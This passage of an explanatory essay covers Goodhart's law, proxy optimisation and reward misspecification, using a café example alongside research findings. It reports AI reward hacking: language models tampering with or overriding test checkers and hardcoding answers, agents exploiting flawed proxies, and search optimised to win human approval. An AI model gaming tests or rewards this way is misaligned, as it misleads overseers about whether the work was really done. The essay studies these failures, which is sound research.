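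*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) analyses the general case. An error has a heavy tail if huge values are rare but not vanishingly rare, as if the software had bugs of every size. Power laws are the standard example. Under a power law, doubling the size of an error divides its frequency by a fixed number, whereas under a bell curve that number grows with the size of the error. El-Mhamdi and Hoang assume that the error is independent of the true value V, and track how V changes among the top-scoring settings as the cutoff rises.

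| True value V | Error | Effect of ever stricter selection |
|---|---|---|
| Bell curve | Bell curve | V keeps rising, while its correlation with the score fades very slowly |
| Evenly spread between 0 and 1 | Exponential | V rises, then levels off |
| Evenly spread between 0 and 1 | Power law | V rises, then falls back to the average of an unselected setting |
| Power law | Power law with a thinner tail | The correlation with the score approaches 1 |
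| Power law | Power law with a thicker tail | Among the top scores, higher scores go with lower V |

They call the levelling-off a weak Goodhart's law, in which further optimisation is useless, and the decline a strong one, in which it does harm. Majka and El-Mhamdi later called the bell-curve case "benign", because V keeps rising even though the score carries less and less information about it.

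The decline happens because a poor setting needs a larger error than a good one to reach the cutoff score. When errors follow a power law, the larger the error needed, the further it exceeds the amount needed on average. So among the settings that reach the cutoff, the poorest tend to have the highest scores.

Selecting too narrowly on a score can be counterproductive even when the score correlates strongly with the true value. El-Mhamdi and Hoang estimate that, with heavy-tailed errors and a correlation of 0.9, this can happen when selecting fewer than about the top half. At a correlation of 0.99, the limit is about the top 14%. Safely selecting the top 1% would take a correlation of 0.99995.

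However, the harm is limited as long as the errors are independent of the true value. If the error follows a power law and the goal is bounded, the owners end up with the equivalent of a café picked at random. They lose a lot if the café was well run to begin with, but only the time they spent optimising if its settings were already arbitrary.

The expected true value can fall below that average only if the errors depend on the true value. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case where worse settings have thicker-tailed errors. The expected true value then falls without limit as selection becomes stricter, even though the errors average zero at every level of quality. Something similar could happen with real cafés if the worst ones were the most likely to have bought thousands of reviews.

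Dependence can reverse the advice to prefer thin tails. In one of Majka and El-Mhamdi's examples, large errors come mostly from poor settings, and the true value falls to its minimum. The true value falls faster when the errors have a thinner tail, because a huge error is then stronger evidence of a poor setting.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulate a recommender system. The user has a fixed taste but grows used to whatever the system shows, and the designers' measure underestimates this effect. The simulation sampled 100,000 versions of the algorithm, which differed only in how far each recommendation moved from the last. Across these versions, the measure had a correlation of 0.8 with the user's true satisfaction. The highest satisfaction any version reached was 56,539, but the version that scored highest on the measure reached only 986. El-Mhamdi and Hoang do not treat this toy model as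 strong evidence about real systems. It does show that a measure can correlate well with satisfaction overall even when the version that scores highest on it, which is the one a search keeps, satisfies the user poorly.

### A cleaning budget that no review mentions

A proxy can also do damage without any random error, if it leaves something out. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, study this in a model with five assumptions:

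1. People value several attributes of the world, and more of each is better.
2. The proxy rises with some of these attributes and ignores at least one.
3. The attributes compete for limited resources, so beyond some point more of one means less of another.
4. Each attribute has a floor, meaning a lowest possible level.
5. The optimiser keeps raising the proxy towards the highest value it can reach.

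Suppose the café has €100 a day to divide between food and cleaning. Reviewers write about the food but not hygiene, because they never see the kitchen. Spending €1 on either food or hygiene gives it a quality of zero, and each doubling of that spending adds one point. The café's true value is the sum of the two qualities, but its review score is the food quality alone.

| Food | Cleaning | Review score | Hygiene | True value |
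|---|---|---|---|---|
| €25 | €75 | 4.64 | 6.23 | 10.87 |
| €50 | €50 | 5.64 | 5.64 | 11.29 |
| €75 | €25 | 6.23 | 4.64 | 10.87 |
| €90 | €10 | 6.49 | 3.32 | 9.81 |
| €99 | €1 | 6.63 | 0.00 | 6.63 |
| €99.99 | €0.01 | 6.64 | −6.64 | 0.00 |

The café starts by spending too much on cleaning, so moving the first €25 to food is a real improvement. After that, each further cut to cleaning still raises the score but lowers the true value. Cutting the cleaning budget from one euro to one cent raises the score by about a hundredth of a point and lowers the true value by 6.6 points. Below one cent, the true value turns negative and keeps falling as the budget approaches zero.

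Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell first prove that if the optimisation converges, every attribute the metric leaves out ends at its minimum. As long as the café still spends anything on cleaning, moving some of that spending to food would raise the score, so the search has not yet converged.

An attribute at its floor isn't necessarily a disaster, but two further conditions together guarantee one. The first is that, for any level of true value, the feasible states that reach at least that level form a compact set. Loosely, pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or bad. In the café, more food eventually exceeds the budget, and less cleaning eventually ruins the place. The second is that the floor of some ignored attribute is low enough. If both hold, endless optimisation drives the true value below any chosen level.

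The café example shows how the proof works. Among all affordable states with a true value of at least 3, one has the highest review score; compactness guarantees that it exists. From that state, the café can still move a little more from cleaning to food, which raises the score again. The highest scores therefore belong to states worth less than 3, and a search that keeps raising the score must end up among them. The same argument works for a true value of 0 or −100, provided the floor leaves room for another cut to cleaning.

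Compactness often comes from diminishing returns. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that it holds if, among other technical requirements, the benefit of putting more resources into an attribute shrinks towards zero as the attribute rises. In their example, the designers of a content platform value advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Well-being is extremely hard to measure, so they optimise only the first two. Overall value rises, levels off and then drops, and the same happens with every other pair of attributes they could have chosen.

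The theorem holds for any method that keeps raising the proxy, so in this model the search method affects only the route and the speed. The theorem does not show how long the decline takes.

In a real café, two of the assumptions would probably fail before the true value got very low. An inspector would close the kitchen if it got too dirty, which limits how far hygiene can fall. Customers who get food poisoning also write reviews, so the score would eventually depend on hygiene. But the software compares one week with the next. If people fall ill only after months of inadequate cleaning, it will already have kept dozens of small cuts to cleaning, and the bad reviews will arrive in a week when it was testing something else.

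### Whether a careful choice of proxy can prevent this

Skalse and colleagues prove that it is usually impossible to choose a proxy that never rewards a change for the worse. They call a proxy hackable if it ranks some worse policy above a better one. Whether a proxy is hackable depends on the set of policies being compared.

Whether a proxy is hackable can depend on the set of policies available. Suppose a cleaning robot's owner values the attic, bedroom and kitchen equally, but the proxy counts only the attic and bedroom. The proxy is unhackable if the robot can only clean a room or leave it, but hackable if the robot can also act at random. Cleaning only the attic every day earns 1 on both the proxy and the true objective. Cleaning the kitchen every day and the bedroom with a probability of 90% earns 0.9 on the proxy and 1.9 on the true objective, so the proxy ranks the worse policy higher.

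In general, a proxy is hackable unless it is constant, which makes it useless, or ranks every policy under consideration exactly as the true objective does. Skalse and colleagues prove this for every set of policies that contains an open set, which is roughly one where the probability of each action can be adjusted slightly in every direction. Such sets include all policies that may choose actions at random, policies that score within some margin of the best possible, and policies that almost always take the same action in a given situation. The result therefore still applies when designers consider only good policies or only nearly predictable ones.

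The underlying reason is geometric. A policy can be represented as a point whose coordinates are how often it takes each action in each situation. A reward function gives each coordinate a weight, so policies that earn the same reward lie on a flat surface. If two reward functions rank policies differently, their surfaces tilt differently, and some small change to a policy raises one reward while lowering the other. Any set of policies that contains an open set allows such a change.

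Skalse and colleagues prove that for any finite set with at least two policies that behave differently, there is an unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to the true objective. This result covers the set of all deterministic policies in the finite environments they study. It also suggests that such a proxy exists for the café's sixteen combinations of price and staffing. Some infinite sets of policies that contain no open set also have such a proxy, but others do not.

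But the owners would struggle to find an unhackable proxy. The proof starts from the true objective and changes it gradually until two policies score the same, and someone who could write down the true objective would hardly need a proxy. For the robot, Skalse and colleagues' rule of thumb is that details can safely be left out as long as, taken together, they don't outweigh any single thing the proxy includes. Suppose the true values of cleaning the attic, bedroom and kitchen are 1, 1.5 and 2, and the proxy counts them equally. That proxy is unhackable. If the kitchen is worth 3, the proxy favours cleaning the other two rooms, worth 2.5 together, over cleaning the kitchen alone.

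A hackable proxy does not always lead to hacking, because the definition requires only that a reversal exists somewhere among the policies, and a search may never find it. Skalse and colleagues admit that their definition is arguably too strict, because it counts policies with a low proxy score and a high true value, which a search is unlikely to find. In their example, an agent learning to wash dishes is not expected to solve climate change.

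### Neth's criticism and two alternatives

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell make a bolder claim than this, since they predict actual harm. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Sven Neth accepts that ignored attributes end at their minimum values, but he thinks compactness is the wrong condition for harm because it is too weak in one way and too strong in another.

Compactness is too weak a condition to guarantee harm, because the harm also depends on the floors. His example matches the café with a budget of €20 and a rule that it must spend at least €1 on cleaning and €1 on food. If the café starts by spending €4 on each and leaves the rest unspent, the true value is 4. Optimising the review score leads it to spend €19 on food and €1 on cleaning, for a true value of 4.25. Compactness holds, but the café ends up slightly better off because the €1 floor on cleaning stopped the decline.

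The compactness condition is too strong because it fails whenever there is a limit to how bad things can get. Suppose true value is rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, with every state kept in the same order. Optimising the review score still moves money away from cleaning. But every affordable state is now worth at least 0, including states with unlimited dirt, because the condition disregards the floors. The set of affordable states worth at least 0 is therefore not compact, and the theorem no longer applies, although nothing about the café has changed.

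Neth proposes two other conditions:

- **Minimal Balance:** in every feasible state with the highest true value, at least one ignored attribute is above its floor.
- **Actual Balance:** some ignored attribute is above its floor today, and every feasible state with that attribute at its floor is worse than today.

Complete optimisation of the proxy cannot reach the best possible state if Minimal Balance holds, and it leaves people worse off than they are now if Actual Balance holds.

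In the €20 café, the best plan is to spend €10 on each, for a true value of 6.64. Optimising the proxy completely leaves the café about 2.4 points below this, wherever it starts. If it starts with €4 on each, only Minimal Balance holds, so the owners miss the best outcome but still gain 0.25 points. If it starts with €8 on each, Actual Balance holds as well, and optimising the same proxy with the same budget lowers the true value from 6 to 4.25.

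Neth finds Actual Balance plausible because the world is already somewhat well-rounded, and people often have reasons for how things are. This seems right for institutions that have had years to adjust, but less so for new or badly run ones. Another weakness of both conditions, shared by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem, is that they describe where optimisation ends up but not how soon things get worse. Neth suggests stopping once true value starts to fall, much as Karwowski and colleagues do in reinforcement learning, but this requires a way to notice the fall.

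### Which real metrics meet the conditions

Neth gives the example of the number of papers a university department publishes, which is a good candidate for Actual Balance. Researchers have limited time, and the count ignores how significant or original the papers are. Today's papers have some significance, and a department that published only variations on the same paper would be worse than most existing ones. So if a department maximised the count, research would probably suffer.

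Citation counts could be an excellent guide to the very best research or a misleading one. El-Mhamdi and Hoang's results imply that this depends on which has the thicker tail, the error in the counts or the value of the research. The errors can be huge, because a paper may collect thousands of citations for reasons unrelated to its quality. But the value of research plausibly has a heavy tail too, since a few papers matter far more than the rest. Finding out which tail is thicker requires a measure of quality that doesn't depend on citations.

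School test scores have a maximum, so one extreme error can't outweigh everything else. They are more likely to fail for causal reasons or because of what they omit. Manheim and Garrabrant describe a teacher who trains students in general test-taking skills, which makes the scores on two tests less closely related. Teaching hours are also limited, so test practice takes time from music or sport. A school that already teaches those subjects well has more to lose than one that teaches nothing well.

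Average star ratings have a maximum, while revenue and running speed do not. Sakana's kernels are the clearest case of heavy-tailed error so far, because some of the fake speed-ups were dozens of times larger than a typical real one. For star ratings, what the metric leaves out seems more important. A clean, well-staffed café probably meets the Actual Balance condition, since customers and baristas would be worse off if it completely neglected cleanliness or staffing. An already filthy café may not meet the condition, and even pursuing only higher ratings could improve the café.

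Neth also lists gross domestic product and step counts. GDP doesn't measure leisure or much of what people value in their surroundings, and both compete with output for time and land. Actual Balance therefore looks plausible for a country that has a fair amount of each, though governments rarely pursue output alone for long. A step count formally meets the condition too, because someone who walked all night instead of sleeping would soon be ill. But going from 3,000 steps a day to 8,000 mostly replaces time spent sitting, and hardly anyone walks so much that the things the count omits begin to suffer.

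If a chess program's owners only want it to win, its win rate against strong opponents meets none of these conditions. The win rate measures everything they want, and playing enough games averages out the luck. It becomes only a proxy if they also want the program to be fun to play against.

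## What local optima and random restarts do to gaming

A search that gets stuck early may never find an exploit, which may leave its owners better off. Suppose the café's software adjusts one setting, from 0 to 9, for how insistently the payment screen asks for a star rating. At 0 the screen never asks. At 3 it asks once and passes any complaint to the baristas, who fix the problem. Above 3 it interrupts customers more and more, and annoyed customers leave worse ratings. But at 9 it blocks payment until the customer taps five stars.

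| Setting | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review score | 30 | 40 | 50 | 60 | 55 | 50 | 45 | 40 | 35 | 90 |
| True value | 30 | 40 | 50 | 60 | 55 | 50 | 45 | 40 | 35 | 5 |

In these invented figures, the review score equals the true value at every setting except 9, so owners who had only used settings 0 to 8 would find no fault with the score.

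Say the software uses steepest ascent, always moving to the better neighbour. Starting from 0, 1 or 2, it climbs to the right and stops at 3. Starting anywhere from 4 to 7, it climbs to the left and also stops at 3. From 8, the neighbours score 40 and 90, so it moves to 9 and stays there. The set of starting points that lead to a given local optimum is called its basin. Here the honest peak at 3 has a basin of eight settings and the gamed peak at 9 has a basin of two. (Software that took the first improvement it came across could leave 8 in either direction. The figures below assume steepest ascent.)

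A café that opens at setting 6 therefore ends up at the best setting, even though its score is badly flawed, because the valley between 3 and 9 keeps it from reaching the exploit. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, distinguishes between what an optimisation method can produce and what a particular search finds. Setting 9 is available from the first day, but most climbs never reach it.

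Protection from the exploit depends on the size of the steps. If the software could move two notches at a time, it would also jump from 7 to 9. With steps of up to five notches, six of the ten starting points lead to the exploit. With steps of up to six, all ten do, because the software can jump straight from 3 to 9.

### What restarts are for

Programmers usually regard getting stuck as a defect, and for many problems it is. In the eight-queens puzzle, eight queens must be placed on a chessboard so that none attacks another. A local search starts with one queen in a random row of each column, then moves one queen at a time within its column to reduce the number of pairs that attack each other. The lecture slides *Local Search* (Weld, 2019) give the standard figures from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's AI textbook. From a random start, hill-climbing solves the puzzle 14% of the time and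 gets stuck the other 86%.

But a successful climb takes only four moves on average and a failed one three, in a space of about 17 million positions, so it makes sense to give up quickly and start again from a new random position. If each climb succeeds with a probability of 0.14, the average number needed is 1/0.14, or about seven. Roughly six failures and one success take 22 moves. According to Weld's table, eight restarts raise the chance of success to 74%, 16 to 92% and 32 to 99%.

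An alternative to restarts is to allow up to 100 consecutive sideways moves, to positions that score the same, which raises the success rate of a single climb from 14% to 94%. These climbs are longer, at 21 moves for a success and 64 for a failure, so finding a solution takes about 25 moves on average, much the same as with restarts. Sideways moves help a search cross a plateau but not a valley, whereas restarts can get past either because they start the search again from a new position.

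If each climb succeeds independently with probability p, then at least one of n climbs succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. The textbook section *4.7 Local Search* works out the case of p = 0.1, where the chance of at least one success is 65% with ten climbs and 99% with 44.

All of this helps in the eight-queens puzzle because the score can't be gamed. A board with no attacking pairs is a solution, and nobody wants anything else from it.

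### What restarts cost when the exploit scores highest

In the café, a restart means turning the dial to a random setting and climbing again. After k climbs, the software keeps the result with the highest review score. Each climb has a 20% chance of ending at 9, because two of the ten starting points lead there. If any climb ends at 9, the software keeps that result, because its score of 90 is higher than the honest peak's 60. It keeps the honest peak only if every climb misses the exploit, which happens with probability 0.8<sup>k</sup>.

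| Climbs (k) | Chance of ending at the gamed setting | Expected review score | Expected true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 66 | 49 |
| 2 | 36% | 71 | 40 |
| 5 | 67% | 80 | 23 |
| 10 | 89% | 87 | 11 |

With k climbs, the expected true value is 5 + 55 × 0.8<sup>k</sup>, which falls towards 5 as k grows. The average true value of the ten settings is 41, so one climb does better than setting the dial at random, but two climbs do slightly worse. The review score keeps improving with more climbs, so an owner who watched only that score would conclude that restarts work very well.

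A search with many random restarts is likely to find an exploit even if its basin is small. The textbook's figures for p = 0.1 also apply to an exploit whose basin covers a tenth of the landscape, so 44 climbs would almost certainly find it. If the basin covers only one starting point in a hundred, 69 climbs have about an even chance of finding it.

The size of a score's error matters less than which options it affects. Wahi gives the example of a score that exceeds the true reward by the same constant everywhere. This score still ranks every option correctly, so searching harder does no systematic harm. In the café example, extra restarts would be harmless if the reviews were 85 points too generous at every setting. They cause trouble because the extra 85 points apply only to setting 9.

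Other ways of escaping local optima also lead to setting 9. Simulated annealing, which researchers at IBM proposed in 1983 for laying out computer chips, accepts a change that lowers the score by d points with probability e<sup>−d/T</sup>, where T is a "temperature" that falls as the search goes on. At a temperature of 10, the software would accept each five-point step down from the honest peak about 61% of the time. To leave setting 9, it would have to accept a 55-point drop, which it would do about 0.4% of the time. In theory, annealing always finds the global optimum, here setting 9, if T falls slowly enough.

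### The optimizer's curse

Even without an exploit, when a search picks the option with the highest estimated value, that option tends to be worth less than its estimate. Smith and Winkler (2006) showed in *The optimizer's curse* that this happens even if each estimate is unbiased, meaning right on average. *Optimizer's curse*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes their simplest illustration. Three options are each worth exactly zero, and each estimate has an independent error drawn from a standard normal distribution. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so whoever chooses that option should expect to get 0.85 less than estimated. With ten such options the gap would be about 1.5, and with a hundred about 2.5.

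This is the regressional form of Goodhart's law as it appears to someone making a single decision. Smith and Winkler found that the further apart the options' true values are, the smaller the expected disappointment. When one option is much better than the rest, it is usually chosen because it really is better. Their 2007 correction replaced some figures affected by a simulation error, but the qualitative finding stood.

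In the café with the dial, the expected disappointment is the gap between the last two columns of the table above. It is 17 points after one climb, 57 after five and 76 after ten. It grows much faster than in Smith and Winkler's illustration and has a different cause. The errors in their illustration are random, but the error at setting 9 repeats every week, so another month at the winning setting would only produce more five-star ratings.

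The usual statistical treatment doesn't help here either. According to *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, Smith and Winkler used hierarchical Bayesian analysis, as did an overlapping paper published a year later. This method in effect pulls extreme estimates towards the average. Pulling every café score halfway to the average of 49.5 turns 90 into about 70 and 60 into about 55. The owners would then expect less from setting 9 but still choose it.

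### When restarts help

Now suppose the owners learn about the payment screen and deduct 40 points from the score of setting 9, which leaves it at 50. The honest peak, which scores 60, is now the best setting on the dial. But a café already at 9 stays there, because the software can only move it to the neighbouring setting, which scores 35.

The basins are the same, since a climb from 8 still picks 50 over 40, but comparing several climbs now gives a different result. The software keeps the honest peak if even one climb finds it, so it ends at the gamed setting only if every climb ends there. The chance of that with k climbs is 0.2<sup>k</sup>, which is 20% for one climb, 4% for two and about 0.03% for five. The expected true value rises from 49 with one climb to 57.8 with two and almost 60 with five.

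| Penalty on setting 9 | Café already at 9 | Café that restarts many times |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 30 | Stays at 9 | Ends at 9 |
| Between 30 and 55 | Stays at 9 | Ends at 3 |
| More than 55 | Climbs back to 3 | Ends at 3 |

In the middle row, the software needs a restart as well as a better metric. An owner who fixes only the metric could see no improvement and mistakenly conclude that the fix was wrong.

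Random restarts bring a search closer to the proxy's global optimum, but they don't make the proxy more accurate. They help if the owners want the highest-scoring behaviour and do harm if it is an exploit. A search stuck at a local optimum keeps whatever it found first. This can preserve a good setting when a flawed metric favours a worse one, but it can also stop the search from improving a bad setting when the metric is accurate.

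### Rewards for partial progress

People who design scores can also add local optima by accident. This often happens with shaping rewards, like the points for hitting targets in CoastRunners.

In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) tried to train a program to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded the program for driving towards the goal but did not punish it for driving away. It rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres near the starting point, earning rewards on the half of each lap that led towards the goal and losing nothing on the other half.

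In *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of slides on a 1999 paper by Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell, Klassen (2016) reduces the problem to four positions in a line, with the goal just beyond the fourth. Each move loses one point, except the move into the goal, which earns 100. To encourage progress, the designer adds three points for each earlier move towards the goal. A step forward now earns two points and a step back loses one, so going forward and back gains one point. Any trip to the goal would score higher with another loop added first, so the highest-scoring plan is to keep looping and never reach the goal.

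Ng, Harada and Russell found a general way to avoid this, the potential-based bonus that CoastRunners lacked. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which can be thought of as height on a hill that rises towards the goal. The bonus for moving from s to a new state s′ must then be

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where γ is the discount factor, the amount by which the learner scales down each reward for arriving a step later. Their theorem is that with a bonus of this form, the policies that are best with the bonus are exactly the ones that are best without it.

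The reason is easiest to see when γ is 1. The bonus for each move is then the change in potential, so the bonuses over a whole journey add up to the potential at the end minus the potential at the start, whatever the route. In the four-position example, let the potentials be 0, 3, 6 and 9, with 9 for the goal as well. A step forward still earns two points, but a step back now loses four. Going forward and back therefore loses two points, as it did without the bonus, and the bonuses on every route from the first position to the goal add up to nine. When γ is below 1, the terms cancel in the same way and leave −Φ at the starting state.

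Klassen adds that this holds for any policy, not just the best one, so nearly optimal policies stay nearly optimal. From a given start, shaping therefore changes every policy's total score by the same amount. Hill-climbing that compares only total scores, like the café's, would make the same moves with or without the bonus. The bonus can help only a learner that uses individual rewards as they arrive, as most reinforcement-learning algorithms do.

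How much it helps in practice varies. The ideal potential for each state is the best total reward obtainable from there. This would make learning easy, but a designer who knew it would already have solved the problem, so designers use an estimate, such as the remaining distance to the goal. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* tested the approach on a humanoid robot and found that it barely sped up learning, though the results were less sensitive to the size of the bonuses than with ordinary shaping.

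The theorem guarantees only that potential-based shaping preserves what is optimal under the designer's original reward. If that reward is a flawed proxy, shaping preserves the flaw too, and in the café setting 9 would still be the optimum.

Designers still hand out bonuses that don't meet Ng, Harada and Russell's condition. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a set of practical lessons from training language models, describes a model that was learning to answer questions by searching for sources. It could earn separate points for searching, for citations that looked well grounded and for using the right format. At first the reward and the accuracy rose together. By step 1,000, the reward was about 0.50, but on questions kept out of training, the share of answers that exactly matched the correct one had fallen from 26.8% to 19.9%. The trainers later doubled the maximum answer length, which didn't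 help, and they concluded that the structure of the reward was at fault. To meet the condition, the points for searching and citing would have had to cancel out by the end of each answer, so a well-formatted wrong answer would have earned no more than any other wrong answer.

### Sudden shifts in behaviour

If an exploit lies across a valley of lower scores, a search that reaches it will change its behaviour suddenly. In the café example, the search would not settle on anything between 3 and 9, so the owners would never see a milder version of the locked payment screen that could warn them.

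The classic evidence for sudden changes is *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* by Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022). They built nine flawed proxies across four simulated tasks: controlling traffic, responding to COVID, giving insulin to a diabetic patient and playing the Atari game Riverraid. They trained agents with neural networks of very different sizes on each proxy. For five of the nine, the true reward fell as the networks grew and scored better on the proxy. In four of those five, it fell abruptly at a certain size, a change they called a phase transition.

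In one case, a self-driving car had to join a motorway, with average speed again used as a proxy for short commutes. Smaller networks learned to merge, which slowed the other traffic slightly. Larger ones learned to stop the car on the slip road and leave it there. The many cars already on the motorway no longer had to brake, so the average speed rose, but the passengers in the stopped car never got anywhere. Stopping is much simpler than merging, so the smaller networks could presumably have learned it too, but their training ended at a different strategy.

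Pan and colleagues compared separate agents, each trained from scratch at a different size. Their phase transitions therefore show that predictions extrapolated from small models may be badly wrong for a large one, not that a single system suddenly changes course. When they tracked training in Riverraid, the proxy and true rewards rose together at first and then diverged. Not all the proxies failed. Another version of Riverraid rewarded the plane for surviving while shooting as little as possible. In that version, larger networks flew better and the true score rose, although some agents found a bug that kept the plane safe by stopping it at the start of the level.

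More recent work has looked at language models during training. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), from OpenAI, describes a model in the o3-mini family that learned to tamper with the tests on programming tasks and did so about 80% of the time by the end of training. *Countdown-Code* (2026) measured several models on HumanEval, a standard set of programming problems, before and after reinforcement learning on a different task. Qwen3-8B's hacking rate rose from 3% to 17%. In training, the models had learned to override the program that checked their answers, but on HumanEval they hardcoded the answers to the visible tests. These before-and-after figures don't show how sudden the changes were.

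*From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) followed the process step by step on problems from LeetCode, a site for practising programming. At first the models tried to rewrite the tests, but most attempts failed because their own solutions couldn't pass even the rewritten versions. This half-built exploit scored badly, as the valley objection predicts, and for a while training moved back towards solving the problems honestly. But the honest peak was low, since the problems were of medium and high difficulty and honest attempts also earned little reward. The models then went back to rewriting tests, using a different method that worked.

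*SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) is the largest study of when hacking starts, covering 325 training runs on LeetCode problems with two small models. In one version of the task, a model could hack by defining the function that tested its own code, and in the other by hardcoding the answers to a few visible examples. For each run, the study recorded the onset of hacking, defined as the first training step at which at least half of the model's answers were hacks.

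How often a model hacked before training did not determine when the onset came, and some models that hacked more at the start took longer to reach it. Repeated runs of the same model with the same settings also reached it at different times. When Deng and colleagues used five real runs to predict the median onset of five others with identical settings, their predictions were off by 24% on average. A simulator fitted to runs of the smaller model had an error of 11%.

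Generating more answers to each problem could also make gaming start earlier, because training can reinforce an exploit only after the model has produced it. Increasing the number of answers, which ranged from 16 to 64, is the closest thing in these experiments to the effect of restarts. If a model produces an exploit in one answer out of a hundred, there is a 15% chance that at least one of 16 answers contains it, and a 47% chance with 64 answers.

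The order of the problems also mattered. Starting with the easy ones, a common practice, led to earlier hacking than many other orderings. Deng and colleagues suggest that this leaves the hard problems for the end, when few honest answers succeed and hacks have little competition. They used the simulator to choose four other orderings, which delayed the onset of hacking by 97% on average in real training. This fits the rebound on LeetCode, where models also returned to hacking when honest solutions earned too little reward. The size of the honest reward seems to matter as much as the drop in reward between honest solutions and hacks. The evidence comes from small models and loopholes that researchers left open on purpose, so the exact figures may not apply to larger models.

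### Demons in imperfect search

The discussion so far has assumed that the landscape stays fixed during the search. In the essay *Demons in Imperfect Search*, the AI safety researcher John Wentworth conjectures that in some landscapes the obstacles get better at trapping the search as it continues.

Wentworth imagines a ball rolling down a hillside with very many dimensions. Some bumps happen to run alongside its path and deflect it slightly. When two bumps push in different directions, the ball follows one of them, which continues to steer it while the other no longer affects it. Over time the ball tends to end up beside the bumps that control it best, such as tall ones and ones that lead it away from competing bumps. Eventually it creeps along a narrow channel between high walls, unable to reach much lower ground nearby. Wentworth calls such obstacles demons. The key idea is a second selection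 process, which favours whatever is good at continuing to steer the search.

A version of this could happen to a café whose software chooses suppliers and keeps any change that raises the week's profit. Some contracts have a cancellation fee. Leaving one of those lowers that week's profit, so the software goes back to it, but it replaces contracts without a fee whenever something slightly better comes along. After a few years, most of the remaining contracts will be expensive to leave, even if none was especially good. If suppliers notice and raise their fees, the software will be even less likely to move away from those contracts.

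Wentworth's own examples come from outside computing. Chemical systems tend towards states of lower free energy, but energy barriers impede this. Some early molecules happened to raise or lower those barriers in ways that produced more of themselves, starting the feedback loop that led to life. Some genes increase their own chance of being inherited, and one that produces mostly sons could spread until the species dies out. One commenter objected that a shortage of females should favour a gene with the opposite effect, then found that the extinction scenario can occur if the gene is on the Y chromosome. In companies, managers may choose projects that make them look good over projects that make money, and some of the projects they choose change how the company evaluates managers.

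These examples make the pattern plausible but do not show that it occurs in neural network training. Readers of the essay also asked how a demon differs from an ordinary local optimum. Wentworth replied that a search can reach a local optimum by chance, but a demon appears only through a process in which obstacles compete and the better trap tends to win. That probably requires a landscape in which a bump that steers the search now will keep steering it later, and Wentworth did not know how to measure this property. One commenter mentioned EURISKO, an early AI program that revised its own rules of thumb, in which one rule received credit for other useful rules by inserting its own name as their creator. The same commenter later thought this was probably just an ordinary local optimum, since nothing suggested that a better parasite would have replaced it.

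Another commenter pointed out that a program searching offline can always return to a saved copy or restart from a random point, so a demon can delay the search but can't trap it permanently. A system that acts in the world has no such guarantee. If the café's software picks new suppliers at random, the café still has to pay the cancellation fees.

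## Whether local search games a metric more than random sampling does

On the ten-setting dial, one random draw lands on the gamed setting 10% of the time, and one climb lands on it 20% of the time. But climbing also produces higher scores in general, so the difference might only reflect a harder search. Scott Garrabrant separated the two effects in a question on the forum LessWrong, *how does gradient descent interact with goodhart*. He asked whether, among settings with the same high proxy score, those found by local search have a lower true value than those found by random sampling.

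To test whether local search games a metric more than random sampling does, a researcher would collect two batches of settings. The first is drawn at random, and the second is drawn at random and then improved by local search on the proxy P. The researcher keeps only the settings whose P score falls in a narrow high band and compares the average true value V of each batch. If the local search batch has the lower average, local search weakens the link between score and goal by more than its higher scores explain.

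The dial example can't show a difference between local search and random sampling, because only setting 9 scores 90, and its true value is 5 whichever method finds it. The question matters when many settings share a score but differ in true value.

### Keeping human approval as a test

Garrabrant often thinks of optimisation as drawing points at random and keeping the best, and counts 2<sup>n</sup> draws as n bits of optimisation. He wanted to know whether this is a good model of methods such as gradient descent. He also illustrated a practical worry with two ways of designing a rocket.

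In procedure A, an AI system optimises a design to meet written specifications, and people review the results one at a time until they approve one. In procedure B, engineers first build a very accurate model of a human. The AI system then optimises for both the specifications and the approval this model predicts, and people again review the results until they approve one.

Both procedures end with a person's approval, but that approval is an independent check only in A. Machine-learning researchers check how well a system has learned by using a test set, which is data the system never trained on. Procedure B already uses people's approval to guide its search, so a rocket might win approval because it flies or because its design happens to persuade people. The café's owners would have the same problem if their software learned what impresses them on their monthly visit and they then relied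 on that visit to judge the café.

Garrabrant suspected that human approval remains a good guide for choosing among even a great many sampled plans, but a bad one for plans that local search has optimised for approval. One commenter shared this suspicion, but on the grounds that local search is the stronger optimiser. Sampling would stop at a plan that people barely approve of, while local search would reach a far higher level of approval. Another commenter doubted that anyone would follow procedure A as described, expecting the engineers to rewrite the specifications after a few bad rockets instead of sampling more designs.

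### Hubinger and Schmidt-Nielsen's experiment

Garrabrant proposed testing the question on artificial functions. Evan Hubinger replied with results from code that he and Peter Schmidt-Nielsen had written at a workshop. Their procedure had five steps:

1. Train a small neural network on random data and treat its output as the true value. It has ten inputs and three hidden layers of ten neurons.
2. Train a second network of the same shape to imitate the first, using only 50 of its values. This is the proxy.
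3. Draw a million random points.
4. Make a copy of each point and improve it with 50 gradient steps on the proxy.
5. Sort both batches into narrow bands of proxy score, 0.01 wide, and compare their true values band by band.

They repeated this ten times and averaged the results. At equal proxy scores, the locally optimised points fairly consistently had lower true values, as Garrabrant had guessed.

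They then trained the proxy to match the true function's gradient at the sampled points, meaning how steeply the value changes along each input, rather than the function's values there. This reversed the result, and the locally optimised points now did better than random points with the same score.

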